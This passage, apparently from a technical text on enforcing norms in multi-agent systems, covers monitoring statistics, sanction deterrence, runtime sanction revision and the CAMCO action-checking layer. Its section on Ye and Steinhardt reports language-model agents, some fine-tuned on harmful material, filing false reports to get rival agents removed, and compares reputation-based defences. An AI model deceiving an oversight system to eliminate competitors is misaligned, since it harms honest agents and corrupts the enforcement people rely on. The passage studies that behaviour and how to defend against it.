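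Agents with their own rewards may also abandon a policy that suits the team. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes how to compute joint strategies in which no agent, in any state, would gain by changing its strategy alone, and how to choose those with the highest combined rewards or probabilities. These methods are part of the PRISM-games software, which the researchers applied to network protocols and robot navigation. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes later additions, including correlated equilibria and a fairness criterion.

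### Monitoring a team in operation

The monitors used in training can keep running after deployment, as long as the events they track are visible in the real environment, and can show when a test result no longer holds. Suppose a team of agents passed the test for a violation rate below 0.1%, and the monitor detects three violations in the first 500 episodes after deployment. At a rate of 0.1%, three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the designer should suspect that something has changed.

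When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If a team breaks a norm in 0.1% of episodes, and the monitor catches every violation but also flags 1% of compliant episodes, about 91% of its alarms are false. The designer should therefore check an alarm before sanctioning an agent.

### When a sanction deters

A robot with a frozen policy doesn't respond to a fine. Sanctions during operation matter for agents that still choose or learn, especially those with their own rewards, such as robots from rival firms that share a warehouse.

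A fine f with detection probability q deters an agent only if qf exceeds its gain g from breaking the norm. In the earlier case with a gain of 4, a fine of 10 and a 30% chance of detection, the designer can deter the agent by raising the fine above 13.3 or the chance of detection above 40%. If the agent has only 12 to lose, raising the fine above 12 has no further effect, so the chance of detection has to exceed one third.

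False alarms weaken the deterrent because compliant agents are sometimes fined too. If a compliant agent is fined with probability q₀, the condition becomes (q − q₀)f > g. With q = 0.3 and q₀ = 0.1, the fine has to exceed 20, compared with 13.3 without false alarms. If q₀ equals q, no fine deters the agent.

An agent that is removed loses its future rewards, so the threat of removal deters it less when fewer episodes remain. An agent that earns 2 per episode and has n episodes left after this one loses 2n if the system removes it. If it gains 4 by breaking a norm and has a 30% chance of being detected, the threat deters it only if n is at least 7.

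These conditions assume that the agent knows the probabilities and cares only about its average payoff, which may not be true of agents built on language models.

### Peer reporting among language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let AI agents report one another for breaking norms. The agents competed in three simulations: advertising products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing afterwards.

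Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a language model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They made others with prompts that ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to misuse the reports.

In the simplest system, any report removed its target, and the bad agents used false reports to eliminate competitors. In the social media and chatbot simulations, agents with the harmful training filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, reports from agents with this training were mostly accurate, probably because an agent there benefits from removing whoever overfishes, whereas in the other two it benefits from removing any competitor. When agents were prompted to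 win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

The sanction condition helps explain the failure, since a false report could bring a gain but never a penalty. Ye and Steinhardt tried four alternatives:

- **Checked:** a small language model checks each report, and the system removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** the system also removes any agent whose report fails the check.
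- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation, and the system checks a target only when the reputations of its reporters add up to at least 2/3.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

An agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v)/(3 + v + φ), with φ = f for RepVote and φ = 3f(f + 1)/2 for EscRepVote

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so its report alone can trigger a check. After one false report, an agent needs two valid reports to return to 2/3 under RepVote and six under EscRepVote. After five false reports, it needs 10 valid reports under RepVote and 90 under EscRepVote. An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false under RepVote and still finish with at least 2/3, but only nine under EscRepVote.

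The scores below compare how well each system removed bad agents while sparing good ones. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

| System | Social media, harmful training | Chatbots, harmful training | Fishing, harmful training | Social media, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishing, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
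| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents told to misuse reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that the system soon removed them. But it removed good agents for honest mistakes and did worse than chance in one case. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, so it is the safer choice when the designer doesn't know what kind of agents will take part.

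Some of the differences may be due to chance. EscRepVote scored 2.76 on social media over eight runs, but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test with the same settings. The labels were also imperfect, since the language model used to label norm-breakers agreed with a stronger model on 81–89% of agents. The scores measure only which agents the system removed, not how often the remaining agents broke norms or how much reward they earned, so they can't establish whether a population met both requirements.

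### Correcting actions before they take effect

Sanctions come after the damage. CAMCO, a software layer for business systems, instead checks joint actions before the agents carry them out. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Each agent proposes the action with the highest utility minus λ times its risk.
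2. CAMCO replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action.
3. It adds up the agents' risks and checks the joint action against the company's rules.
4. If the joint action follows the rules and its risk is within the limit, the agents carry it out.
5. Otherwise, CAMCO raises λ and asks for new proposals. After a maximum number of rounds, it gives up and falls back on the last arrangement known to comply.

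Pasupuleti and colleagues simulated 500 episodes each of payment approvals, payroll changes and software deployments. The ranges below cover the three tasks.

| Method | Joint actions that break a rule | Episodes without an acceptable joint action | Utility, as a share of the unconstrained best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without constraints | 18.6–31.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules that reject forbidden actions | 0% | 8.4–18.6% | 65.8–74.6% |
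| Separate multiplier for each agent | 3.8–9.4% | 2.6–5.8% | 89.3–93.4% |
| CAMCO | 0% | 0.8–2.0% | 92.1–96.8% |

The zero violation rate follows from step 4, which rejects any joint action that breaks a rule. CAMCO also kept much more utility than fixed rules did, which is more informative. The experiment would also need to include agents with separate multipliers and the same final check to distinguish the effect of the negotiation from that of the check.

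The theorem about CAMCO guarantees only that it finds an acceptable joint action or reports failure within the maximum number of rounds. Any loop with a final check and a round limit gives the same guarantee. Raising λ addresses risk but not conflicts between agents. Suppose exactly one of two robots must be in aisle A, both propose A, and neither aisle carries any risk. If CAMCO corrects each proposal as though the other robot will stay in A, it moves both to B. A higher λ doesn't change their next proposals, so the same thing can happen in every round.

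The fallback also assumes that the last compliant arrangement still complies. A robot parked in the packing zone complies while the zone is empty but breaks the norm when a person walks in. CAMCO maximises utility within the rules but has no reward threshold, so the designer has to check afterwards whether the result is enough.

### Revising sanctions from operating data

If a team fails its tests even though some compliant policy could reach the threshold, the designer can retrain it. If the requirements conflict, or the agents belong to other people, the designer may have to change the norms or the sanctions.

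Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, proposed software that automatically revises norms that appear ineffective. Their later paper, *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), kept the norm fixed and changed only its sanction. They simulated cars on a ring road with a speed limit. The city's goals were short trips and few stationary cars.

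Each driver has a budget for breaking the speed limit and speeds if the sanction is no higher than that budget. Suppose that 60% of drivers have a budget of 2, 30% have a budget of 3 and 10% have a budget of 0. With a sanction of 1 or 2, up to 90% of drivers may speed. A sanction of 3 reduces this to 30%, and a sanction of 4 deters everyone.

The software uses a Bayesian network, a model of how events affect one another's probabilities, to learn how often the city reaches its goals when drivers obey the limit and when they don't. Suppose that these rates are 90% and 50%. If half the drivers speed, the city reaches its goals 70% of the time. To reach them 80% of the time, it needs the share of speeding drivers to fall to 25%:

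0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.8

The software then looks for the sanction that should bring speeding closest to that share. In six scenarios with 256 possible combinations of sanctions, this method needed 4.98 steps on average to find a suitable one, compared with an average of 92.39 for three methods that didn't use the data. That average is high mainly because one of the three did very badly, and the best of them needed 31.48 steps.

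*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz) extended the approach to two norms, one on speed and one on the distance between cars. In the hardest of 12 experiments, only three of the 256 combinations were good enough. The best method found one after 12 steps on average, and the other five methods took 21 to 52. Trying combinations at random would take about 64 attempts.

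Both studies assume good estimates of the drivers' preferences, and the 2019 study also assumes monitors that detect every violation. If a monitor caught only a quarter of violations, a sanction of 4 would cost a speeding driver 1 on average, and 90% of the drivers in the example could afford that.

The ring road also shows how revision can work against compliance. In one scenario, the city reached its goals only if some drivers broke the speed limit in three of the four traffic conditions, so the software had to keep sanctions low enough to allow this. That makes sense if the norm only serves those goals, but if compliance is itself a requirement, the designer should consider only sanctions that keep violations within the budget.

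Sometimes the norm itself needs to change. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues) uses operating data to write and revise conditional prohibitions with deadlines.

### Learning new rules from failures

In *Leveraging Organizational Guidance Policies with Learning to Self-Tune Multiagent Systems*, Harmon, DeLoach and colleagues let an organisation learn rules about which agent should do which job. The organisation follows these "guidance policies" but suspends them when they would prevent it from reaching its goal.

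After each failure, the software considers a rule against giving that job to that agent in any situation. It scores the rule by comparing the situations in which the assignment worked with those in which it failed. If the assignment worked in two situations and failed in eight, the general rule scores:

1 − 2/(2 + 8 + 8) = 0.89

This is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the software adopts the rule. If the assignment worked in eight and failed in two, the score is only 0.33, and the software searches for a narrower rule, such as one that applies only after the agent has done a similar job.

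In a simulated bomb-disposal team, one robot's gripper was too small for large bombs. In 1,000 runs, the robot failed 14,879 times without learning and once with it. But in a second experiment, where two patrol robots had trouble in the same area, the improvement didn't last. One robot failed 133 times without learning and 12 times during the first 1,000 runs with it, but 102 times in a later 1,000 runs that used the learned rules. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the software suspended all the rules at once whenever they blocked progress. They propose suspending the least reliable rules first, but didn't test this.

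The failures in these experiments were unfinished jobs rather than broken norms. A designer could use the same method to improve a team's return, but would have to enforce strict norms separately, for example with an action mask, so that the software could never suspend them.

### Testing again after a revision

Each revision requires new tests, and each test adds another chance of approving a bad team. To keep the total chance of approving a team that violates the norms too often below 5%, however many revisions follow, the designer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and halve the allowance for each later test. To show that the violation rate is below 0.1%, the first test then requires 3,688 episodes without a violation, and each later test requires about 693 more than the one before.
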